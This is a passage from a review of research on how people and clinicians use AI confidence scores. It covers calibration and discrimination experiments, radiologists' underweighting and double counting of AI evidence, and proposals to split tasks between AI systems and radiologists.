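where A is the logarithm of the odds that the adviser gives to one of the two answers. With α = 1 and β = 0, the advice stays as it was. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer never changes, and neither does the order of the cases by confidence, so this experiment varies calibration without touching discrimination.

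Exaggerating an adviser's confidence can help when a person averages the advice with her own judgement. Suppose she is 65% sure that a photograph shows New York rather than Chicago, and the advice is "Chicago, 60%". Averaging the two leaves New York at 52.5%, so she keeps her answer. If the advice is exaggerated to "Chicago, 80%", New York drops to 42.5% and she switches. Switching helps only if the photograph shows Chicago, so exaggeration improves accuracy overall only if the adviser is right more often than she is in the cases where it changes her answer.

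The researchers recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and gave each person either the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice raised final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it added 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The gains were larger on those two tasks, where the advice was right about 90% of the time, than on the other two, where it was right 78%.

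The adviser was more accurate on every task than the participants, who got between 64% and 73% right when working alone in the first round. Zhang and colleagues had already warned about this kind of design. They discuss an earlier study of lie detection in which the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so anything that made people follow the model improved their results. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their exaggerated advice can mislead users, and say the method is not ready for practical use. They did not test experts, or whether people would notice the exaggeration over time.

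### An experiment in which both kinds of miscalibration hurt

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, also used photographs of US cities, but with an adviser that was barely better than the participants, at 70% accuracy compared with 65% for people working alone. Three groups of 42 people received equally accurate advice, but the adviser's average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Each person judged 10 practice photographs and then 30 more, without learning which answers were right.

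A second experiment with 126 new people repeated this with extra help. Before the practice round, the researchers told each group whether its adviser was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also told people after each practice photograph whether they had been right, and at the end of the round how accurate the adviser had been. The table shows the results on the 30 main photographs:

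| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted, no help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People followed the adviser more when it was more confident, and the calibrated adviser helped them most. If the group with the calibrated adviser began near 65% accuracy, it ended near 77%, better than either the adviser or people alone. The adviser's overconfidence led people to give up their own correct answers, which matters much more when the adviser is only 5 points more accurate than they are. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' version of the city task, the advice was right 87% of the time and people were right 71% of the time, so following the advice more often was less risky.

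Without help, most participants did not notice the miscalibration. Only 29% of those with the underconfident adviser and 26% of those with the overconfident one described it correctly. With help, about three-quarters did, but their decisions were no more accurate. Among those helped, participants with the overconfident adviser followed its wrong answers less often but also rejected more of its right ones. They trusted its predictions less, even though its accuracy had not changed.

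The warning may have contributed to the problem. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, which is twice the actual gap. Anyone who took the example literally would overcorrect. Li and colleagues conclude that the solution is to calibrate the scores, because warning people about miscalibrated scores does not undo the harm.

The experiment tests only the average level of confidence. Li and colleagues called the adviser calibrated if its average confidence equalled its accuracy, and let the scores for individual photographs vary by up to 15 points around that average. An adviser that showed 70% on every photograph would meet this definition. The result is therefore evidence that the average level affects people's decisions, but not that people can use differences between scores.

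### Skin-cancer screening by lay people

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared calibrated and uncalibrated confidence scores from a real image classifier. Fifty people without training in skin-cancer diagnosis judged 15 photographs, 3 of melanomas and 12 of harmless moles. They gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. The model was right on 12 of the 15. Its raw confidence averaged 88%, and recalibration lowered this to 80%, the same as its accuracy.

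Each participant saw one of four displays: the model's answer alone, the answer with its raw percentage, the answer with the calibrated percentage, or the answer with the calibrated score written as a frequency. For a score of 72%, participants with the frequency display were told that out of 100 similar images, the model would classify 72 as benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

The calibrated percentage was no better than the raw one. With either of them, people who disagreed with the model were no more likely to switch to its answer when it was confident than when it was unsure. Only with the frequency display did switching follow the model's confidence. None of the displays reduced over-reliance:

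| Display | Switched to a wrong answer from the model |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

These differences could easily be due to chance, and with about 12 people per display the study could have missed a fairly large effect. The study found an effect of format, though it is sometimes cited as evidence about calibration. No group saw uncalibrated frequencies, because Cao and colleagues considered it wrong to present a raw score as a real frequency. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the frequency display worked because its numbers were calibrated.

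The frequency display also changed more than the wording. Its last number is roughly the square of the confidence, so 60% becomes 36 out of 100 and 95% becomes 90 out of 100. This widens the gap from 35 points to 54, which may have made the model's uncertainty easier to notice. A fairer test of format would simply tell participants that the model is right on 72 of 100 similar images.

Following the confidence score more closely did not protect people from the model's errors, because the model was sometimes confident when it was wrong. It called one melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, though 86% of participants had correctly called it cancer on their own. People who used the score as intended would have been most likely to give up the right answer on that image.

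The score also could not correct errors that the person and the model shared. Participants agreed with the model from the start in 375 of the 750 judgements, and changed their minds in only 6 of these. Agreement raised their confidence by 14 points on average, whether or not the shared answer was right. Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 53% before the advice to 67% after it, still well below the model's 80%.

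### A benefit from showing uncertainty

Larger experiments have found that displaying uncertainty can help. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2024) had 445 people predict incomes, credit risk or whether students would pass a course. One group had no advice, one saw the model's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The prediction alone produced most of the improvement in accuracy. Showing the uncertainty as well added a smaller gain that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy better.

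Still, few people did better than the model. Only 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone did so, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues suggest that this was because people and the model had the same information, much as in the census task of Zhang and colleagues.

The researchers describe the scores as well calibrated, but their check does not establish this. To estimate the uncertainty for a case, they made 100 slightly altered copies of it and recorded the model's probability for each. They then calculated the Brier score of the copies against the true answer, which was low where the model was right and high where it was wrong. With two possible answers, this pattern is almost bound to appear, because the squared error is below 0.25 whenever the model gives the true answer a probability above 50%, and above 0.25 whenever it gives less. A model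 that gave every answer 99% confidence but was right only 85% of the time would pass the same test, scoring 0.0001 on each right answer and 0.98 on each wrong one.

The experiment also had no group with miscalibrated scores, so it supports showing people some measure of the model's uncertainty but doesn't establish how much calibration contributes. Participants saw the right answer after every case, so they could learn from experience how reliable the scores were. Participants in the skin-cancer study had no such feedback, which may be one reason they made so little use of the percentages.

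### Calibration judged one case at a time

The largest reported benefit of calibration comes from *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 184 people answered 20 five-option logic puzzles and could revise each answer after seeing advice. The advice came from a script that was right on 10 of the puzzles and labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "calibrated" confidence and by 2 points on puzzles with "miscalibrated" confidence.

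Fregosi and colleagues did not use "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" in their usual sense. They called a piece of advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The advice was calibrated for 8 puzzles and miscalibrated for 7. For the other 5, it had medium confidence.

By this study's definition, a calibrated adviser will still give some "miscalibrated" advice unless its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If it gives ten answers with 80% confidence, about eight will be right and two wrong. The eight count as calibrated and the two as miscalibrated, even though the adviser's confidence matches its accuracy.

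Every participant saw the same 20 pieces of advice in the same order, so no one worked with a calibrated adviser while someone else worked with a miscalibrated one. The comparison is between puzzles on which the adviser's confidence was a good guide to whether the advice was correct and puzzles on which it was misleading. This tests discrimination at least as much as calibration. Recalibrating the adviser would not turn the misleading cases into helpful ones, because recalibration cannot distinguish the confident answers that are wrong from those that are right.

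The study shows that people respond to confidence labels. When participants were wrong and the advice was right, they accepted high-confidence advice more often than not and mostly rejected low-confidence advice. The paper reports these patterns both by confidence level and by calibration. The figures are almost identical because the two comparisons use the same puzzles, since all the right advice in the miscalibrated group came with low confidence.

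Even the difference between 20 points and 2 is hard to interpret, because Fregosi and colleagues do not report how many pieces of advice were right in each group of puzzles. Suppose the advice was right on 6 of the 8 calibrated puzzles and 2 of the 7 miscalibrated ones. People in a pilot study got about 26% of the puzzles right on their own. If they had adopted 40% of the advice at random, ignoring the labels, accuracy would have risen by about 20 points in the first group and 1 point in the second. The labels clearly had some effect, but this hypothetical example shows that its size cannot be determined from the 20-point and 2-point figures. The two groups also contained different puzzles, so one group may have been harder.

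A cleaner experiment would keep the puzzles and the advice the same for everyone. One group would see calibrated confidence scores, and another would see the same scores raised or lowered without changing their order. A separate comparison would keep the scores calibrated but vary how well they distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Why calibrated scores can mislead a rational person

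None of these experiments shows what people could achieve if they used the scores perfectly. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that even a rational person with a perfectly calibrated model may be unable to make the best decisions when she has to combine her own judgement with the model's.

Suppose a person checks 400 moles. The model gives half of them a 40% probability of cancer and the other half 60%. Before seeing this number, she is either worried about a mole or not:

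| Model's probability | Her own judgement | Moles | Cancers | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Not worried | 100 | 10 | Benign |
| 40% | Worried | 100 | 70 | Cancer |
| 60% | Not worried | 100 | 80 | Cancer |
| 60% | Worried | 100 | 40 | Benign |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the 200 moles it scored at 40% are cancers, as are 120 of the 200 it scored at 60%. Her worry is also informative, since 55% of the moles that worry her are cancers, compared with 45% of the others. But the two are confusing together, perhaps because at 40% she sees a warning sign that the model missed, while at 60% she is alarmed by the same harmless ragged edge that raised the model's score.

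The best decisions get 300 of the 400 moles right, or 75%, but they require her to call a worrying mole cancer when the model gives it a 40% chance of cancer and benign when the model gives it 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez rule this out by assuming that a rational person who decides on "cancer" would not switch to "benign" merely because her own confidence or the model's had gone up. The best rule that meets this condition is to answer "benign" only when the model gives 40% and she is not worried. It gets 280 moles right, or 70%.

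More data would not necessarily help. The proof also covers a model whose confidence equals the true probability given its inputs, since the person may have other information. Deferral rules have a similar limit when a doctor has information that the system lacks.

She needs a score aligned with her own confidence. The score is perfectly aligned if cancer never becomes less common when the model's probability rises, her own confidence rises, or both do. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule. In the example it is 40 percentage points, because at a model probability of 60%, cancer is present in 80% of the moles that do not worry her but only 40% of those that do.

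Some rational rule always makes the best decisions when alignment is perfect, and some rational rule comes close when violations are small. If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and violations exceed α in only a small share of cases, the best rational rule scores at most 2.5α below the optimum. An α of 0.02 thus lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the model would then show 10% or 80% for moles that do not worry her, and 70% or 40% for those that do. She could answer "cancer" whenever the number is above 50%, and would be right 75% of the time. This requires her to state her judgement before the model shows its number, and developers need past cases that record her confidence and the true diagnosis.

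The theorem establishes that such situations exist, but not how common they are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also compared four real decision tasks and found that people tended to decide better where the scores were more aligned, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

### A card game that varied alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) designed a card game to vary alignment directly (*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*). The computer picks a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player sees 21 cards from the pile, guesses the colour of the picked card and says how confident they are. An AI then gives its probability that the card is red, and the player can revise the guess. Each player played 24 rounds and earned money for correct guesses.

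The researchers calibrated the AI by pairing each of its probabilities with two piles of cards, one with more red cards than the probability indicated and one with fewer by the same amount. For example, they could pair a probability of 54% with piles containing 42 and 28 red cards. They controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, they made misleading cards four times as likely to appear. A player would typically see about 8 red cards out of 21 from the pile with 42, and about 15 out of 21 from the pile with 28, so the cards suggested the wrong colour when the AI was of little help. A second group saw a fair sample, and a third saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the piles.

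The maximum alignment error was 20 points in the least aligned group, 6 for the fair sample and 10 for the exaggerated one. Among players who first chose the wrong colour for the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the right one. The least aligned group did worst even though its AI had the lowest measured calibration error (3.6 points, against 5.5 and 9.0), so calibration error was a poor guide to how useful the advice would be.

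A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the least aligned group, but with the AI's probabilities recalibrated for each level of the player's confidence, using data from 302 additional players. Recalibration cut the maximum alignment error from 20 points to 12, but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for that gain was strong when players had begun with the right colour and weak when they had not.

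The theorem explains only part of these results. The researchers calculated that a perfectly rational player could have done almost equally well in every group, so the much larger differences in actual play must have another cause. They suggest that disagreements with a better-aligned AI may offer more chances to learn when to trust it. Changing the cards also changed how good the players' own information was. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing only rounds with equally good first guesses, but a wrong guess based on a fair sample may still be easier to correct than one based on a misleading sample.

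### Other ways to show uncertainty

If people use percentages poorly, a different display might help. Marusich and colleagues tested four displays of the same uncertainty on 600 new people. Each showed either a single probability or a range, drawn as either a needle on a dial or a plot of dots. The researchers expected the range and the dots to help most, but accuracy was practically the same with all four. The frequency display in the skin-cancer study did change behaviour, though the sample was much smaller and the numbers shown widened the differences between cases.

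In a randomised experiment published in 2024, Cresswell and colleagues gave some people conformal prediction sets, which grow when the model is unsure, and others fixed-length lists that contained the correct answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. Since both kinds of list were equally reliable on average, the advantage must come from how the sets vary from case to case, so this too is a benefit of discrimination. Another 2024 experiment, by Zhang, Hullman and colleagues, compared conformal sets with the model's single best answer and with a fixed number of top answers. The sets were no better on easy images, and sometimes worse, but they helped people label images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small.

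People usually judge a language model's confidence from its wording. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which was possible because the internal scores contained information missing from the usual wording.

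## What clinicians do with AI probabilities and uncertainty warnings

The volunteers in most of those experiments had no more information about a case than the model had. Radiologists have years of training and can usually read the patient's history as well as the image, so they have more to contribute when they use a model for a second opinion. Whether they benefit depends on how they weigh the model's probability against their own judgement.

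### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. For each possible finding, such as a cloudy area in the lung (airspace opacity), the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was. They also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

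The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether to also show them an AI's probabilities, the patient's history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only the image. Before they began, the radiologists read how CheXpert had performed compared with other radiologists and saw its output for 50 example patients.

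The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients in each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The second and third designs show how a radiologist's probability for the same patient changes between conditions.

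Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital as the correct answer. They counted a finding as present if that average was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those experts, who could all be wrong about the same patient.

On the two main findings, the AI detected disease with an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it moved their own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the patient's history did help, reducing their average distance from the correct answer by 4%.

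Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The AI's probabilities helped when they were close to zero and did harm when they were in the middle of the range. They improved the judgments of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened the judgments of those who had been confident that the finding was absent. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would not do worse with more of it, since they could ignore whatever was useless, so the radiologists must have weighed the AI's probabilities wrongly.

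### Underweighting and double counting

To find out what they were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI:

log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without the AI.

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a ratio, which is how often the AI gives that probability when the finding is present divided by how often it does so when the finding is absent. If a clinician weighs everything correctly, b and d are both 1, and she counts the AI's evidence only to the extent that it adds to what she already knows.

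The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. They also found that the formula fitted best when it treated the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own. Both came largely from the same X-ray, so radiologists who treat them as independent count some of the evidence twice.

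Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and that the radiologist and the AI are each perfectly calibrated on their own. The last column applies the estimated weights:

| Where the evidence comes from | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Correct combination | Radiologist after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different signs | 30% | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| The same shadow | 30% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

In the first row, the AI has picked up something the radiologist missed. Her probability should fall to 7%, but she underweights the AI and lowers it only to 23%. In the second row, both have reacted to the same faint shadow, so the AI's 30% adds no new information. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so she counts the shadow a second time and raises her probability to 40%. Had she given the AI full weight, she would have raised it to 62%. Underweighting therefore reduces the error from double counting,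 and urging radiologists to trust the AI more could make them less accurate on cases like the second.

Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she puts a scan at 60%, and the AI usually gives such scans about 60% too. If it gives this one only 30%, she should lower her estimate. But because 30% is above the usual 10%, she treats it as evidence for the finding, and with the estimated weights she goes up to 67%. In the data, radiologists raised their own probability on average when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, whereas correct weighing would have lowered it.

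Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by what would happen to someone who treated the AI's evidence as independent. A negative change means that seeing the AI brought the radiologists closer to the correct answer:

| Effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of readings | Change in distance from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25% | −9.5 points |
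| Moves the right way, but may go too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about 0.2 points, which is practically zero. Underweighting alone would not produce the two losses, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the truth.

The two errors are an interpretation of the radiologists' behavior, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The researchers leave open whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand how the AI works. They also tested another explanation, that radiologists readily raise their probabilities but are reluctant to lower them because they fear liability. This explanation fit the data less well, since radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

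The experiment did not vary the AI's calibration, and better calibration would not prevent double counting. In the shared-shadow example, both 30% figures are perfectly calibrated, but the radiologist still needs to know how much the AI adds to her own view. One way to show her is Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's method, which calibrates the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence.

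### Should the AI or the doctor decide alone?

Agarwal and colleagues also used the AI's probability for each case to work out whether to leave the decision to the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's output. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at zero, and estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed finding.

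For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's probability. The most accurate of these policies reduced the harm from errors and saved about $4.90 per case compared with having a radiologist read every case alone.

Radiologists using the AI rarely did better than both the AI alone and radiologists alone. When the AI gave a finding a very low probability, seeing that probability helped radiologists, but the AI alone did even better. When the probability was intermediate, radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing the probability made them worse. The resulting policy is close to CoDoC's rule of sending cases with middle scores to a doctor, except that the doctor should not see the score.

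This conclusion holds only while radiologists keep making the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI, and they call for research on training and longer experience. The AI's effect already varies between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with it than without it.

Radiologists' initial reluctance to follow an AI may not last. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They also each read nearly twice as many scans per month, with no change in patient deaths. The fall in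 rejections does not show that the radiologists had learned to weigh the AI's answers, because rejections would also fall if they had stopped checking those answers carefully.

Another objection is that the calculation treats each finding separately. A radiologist may be needed for one finding on an X-ray but not for another, and if she has to open the image anyway, letting the AI decide the other findings saves her little time. Agarwal and colleagues say their approach suits cases where the referring doctor is concerned about one finding.

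The three options also leave out combining the radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's by formula. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* suggests that this might help much more than showing radiologists the AI's output. Radiologists had an AUROC of 0.830 alone and 0.840 after seeing the output, while the AI alone had 0.859. Combining their scores with the AI's gave 0.884. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might report different probabilities once they know a formula will adjust them.

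### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

AI advice has improved doctors' accuracy in other experiments. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) tested more than 300 medical professionals on six kinds of diagnosis, including knee MRI, heart traces and endoscopy. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and their accuracy then rose by 2 percentage points on average. They relied on the AI appropriately well below 50% of the time. Failing to use the AI's advice was more common and more damaging than relying on it too much, which agrees with the underweighting in the chest X-ray experiment.

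Doctors can also make mistakes by relying on an AI that is wrong. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without an AI. On cancers the AI had missed, radiologists reading without it had 32% higher sensitivity. The test set included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives, so AI errors were far more common than in routine screening, and the study cannot show how many cancers a hospital would miss this way.

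The two results are compatible. A radiologist who gives the AI a quarter of the proper weight still shifts her estimate towards the AI's when the AI is wrong, and a small shift is enough to change her decision if she was close to the threshold for recalling the patient. The weight is also an average across cases, and she may follow the AI when it confirms that a mammogram looks normal but resist it when it contradicts her.

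### Which radiologists gain from the AI

A hospital might hope to give the AI only to the radiologists it helps. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues looked for ways to identify these radiologists, using data on 140 of the 227 radiologists and 15 findings. They compared the average error in each radiologist's probabilities with and without the AI.

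A radiologist who happens to read badly without the AI on the day of the test will look both weak and much improved by it, even if the AI did nothing. Yu and colleagues avoided this bias by measuring each radiologist's unaided skill and her improvement on separate cases. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would gain, so a hospital cannot assume that its least experienced radiologists will benefit most from the AI.

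Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, how well each radiologist's average confidence matched her accuracy. This trait is the radiologist's calibration, which is separate from the AI's. A radiologist who knows how often she is wrong should be better at judging when to defer to the AI.

Martin found that less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than others with similar confidence gaps, and that better-calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. An improvement of one standard deviation in calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points. This is nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points, but tiny compared with the variation between patients.

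The association with calibration is also fragile. It was not statistically significant among the 159 radiologists in the first design alone, and it narrowly missed significance when every radiologist counted equally (p = 0.054). It was also not significant when Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error in ten groups instead of by the overall gap (p = 0.24). The study did not change the radiologists' calibration, so it cannot show that training them to judge their own accuracy would help them use an AI.

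### What happens when the AI is unsure

If uncertain predictions do the most harm, an AI could warn doctors when it is unsure. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on how doctors respond. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases: without help, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the AI's diagnosis, an explanation and an indication of its certainty.

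The warning barely affected how confident the clinicians were in their own diagnoses. In the second phase, when they could not see the AI's certainty, their average confidence score was 7.54 when the AI was confident and 7.47 when it was uncertain, probably because images that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. In the third phase, when the certainty was displayed, the scores were 7.82 and 7.69, which widened the difference by only 0.06 points. Trust in the AI's answers was practically the same whether it was confident (6.95) or uncertain (6.96).

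The study could not isolate the effect of the warning, because certainty and explanations appeared together and every clinician went through the phases in the same order. The difference of 0.13 points was statistically significant and the earlier one of 0.07 was not, but this does not show that the two differ from each other. The AI's diagnosis had a larger effect on accuracy, which rose from 66% in the first phase to 72% in the second. Adding explanations and certainty raised it only to 73%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

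Doctors have good reason to take over when an AI is unsure. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI with nine physicians at identifying acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients. The combined judgement of the other physicians served as the correct answer. The AI was more accurate overall (0.847 against 0.808), but the physicians were more accurate (0.698 against 0.596) on the 20.8% of X-rays where the AI's probability was near the middle of the range.

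These figures show that the physicians and the AI were good at different cases. They do not measure the effect of showing physicians a warning, because the physicians read every X-ray without seeing the AI's output. The researchers combined the answers afterwards, using the AI's answers where its confidence was high and the physicians' answers for the rest. A lead of 10 points on a fifth of the X-rays should add about 2 points overall, and accuracy did rise from 0.847 to 0.869. Averaging the AI's and physicians' answers with the best weights gave 0.871 but required physicians to read every X-ray.

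The reverse arrangement, in which physicians read first and used the AI only when they were unsure, reached just 0.824. Physicians were unsure about only 5.6% of the X-rays, so the AI had little chance to correct them. On those X-rays, the AI was right 79% of the time and the physicians 63%. Farzaneh and colleagues note that making an AI available to physicians resembles this weaker arrangement, because confident physicians will often not consult it.

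### Experiments on showing uncertainty since 2025

Two recent experiments varied the confidence or uncertainty information people saw and measured how they responded. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), participants diagnosed breast cancer with advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. A low confidence score made them trust the AI less, agree with it less often and take longer over the diagnosis. A high score did not significantly change trust, agreement or diagnosis time.

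The high score was associated with a very small but statistically significant fall in diagnostic performance. The paper's suggested explanation is that participants relied too much on the AI, but the evidence for this is weak because agreement did not rise significantly. Low confidence, by contrast, led participants to slow down, as a hospital would want, and they responded more strongly than the dermatologists did.

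*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* tested a different display. Nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans of the spine, sometimes with an indication of the AI's uncertainty and sometimes without, for a total of 270 evaluations:

| Measure | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outlines (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
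| Rated quality of the outlines | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Physicians may have saved time by going straight to the doubtful parts of an outline, or by checking the rest less carefully. These measures can't distinguish between the two, because none of them records whether physicians found the AI's errors. The higher quality ratings are a reason for caution, since displaying uncertainty does not make an outline more accurate. Junior physicians' trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7, and they may also be the least able to spot a bad outline.

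Neither experiment compared calibrated scores with uncalibrated ones. A single query in each of PubMed and arXiv, limited to work from 2025 onwards, found no study that did so with practising clinicians, but such a narrow search could easily have missed one. The direct evidence on calibration therefore still comes from volunteers judging photographs, cards and moles. It is not known whether clinicians would respond the same way.

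### The proposal to separate roles

Based on results like these, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, and the physician Eric Topol argued in an editorial in *Radiology* that hospitals should give AI systems and radiologists separate jobs (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2025). Rajpurkar said the problem was that "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves."

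RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they propose:

- The AI goes first, for example by assembling the patient's history from medical records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital divides the cases, giving some to the AI, some to a radiologist and the rest to both.

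Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix these workflows. A trauma centre might have the AI review chest X-rays first overnight, but have radiologists review them first when teaching trainees.

Of the three arrangements, dividing cases has the most support, from calculations by Agarwal and colleagues and by Farzaneh and colleagues, although both used existing readings. Having the AI assemble the history has indirect support, because seeing the history improved radiologists' accuracy in the experiment. But those radiologists read the history itself, and an AI's summary might omit an important detail. Neither experiment tested an AI that drafts the report after the radiologist has decided.

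Separate roles may also be hard to maintain. If an AI clears the normal X-rays and passes on only the abnormal ones, the radiologist knows that the AI found something in each X-ray she receives. She must then decide how much weight to give that fact, which is the problem that separate roles were meant to remove. Agarwal and colleagues raise a similar concern that dividing the cases under their own policy may change how difficult radiologists expect each one to be. An overnight review creates the same problem if the radiologist sees the AI's conclusion in the morning.

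Cabitza and colleagues would instead keep the AI as a second opinion and try to improve how doctors use it. They propose measuring appropriate reliance when developers build a system, when hospitals train clinicians and when regulators assess the product. Their approach depends on doctors learning to use good advice more often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues observed a fall in rejected clots, which suggests that doctors' habits can change, but the double counting in the chest X-ray experiment suggests that following the AI more often is not enough.

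Rajpurkar and Topol present their scheme as a framework for hospitals to test. They call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, and want hospitals to publish the results. They also suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use, because the US Food and Drug Administration's safety review does not cover how a system fits into a hospital's work.

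## Estimating clinical utility before a trial

Pilot programmes take years, and a hospital choosing between several models cannot try all of them on patients. It can instead use past cases to estimate whether acting on a model's probabilities would do more good than harm.

Neither accuracy nor calibration error estimates clinical utility. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model that calls everyone healthy is right 90% of the time but misses every case, a problem that *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) describes in screening for rare conditions. A model that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help clinicians choose whom to treat. Both measures also leave out how much harm each kind of error does.

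### From a treatment threshold to net benefit

A doctor's treatment threshold already contains that information. Let P be the gain from treating a patient who has the disease, and L the loss from treating one who does not. As Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) explain in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, treating someone with probability p of disease is worthwhile if

pP > (1 − p)L.

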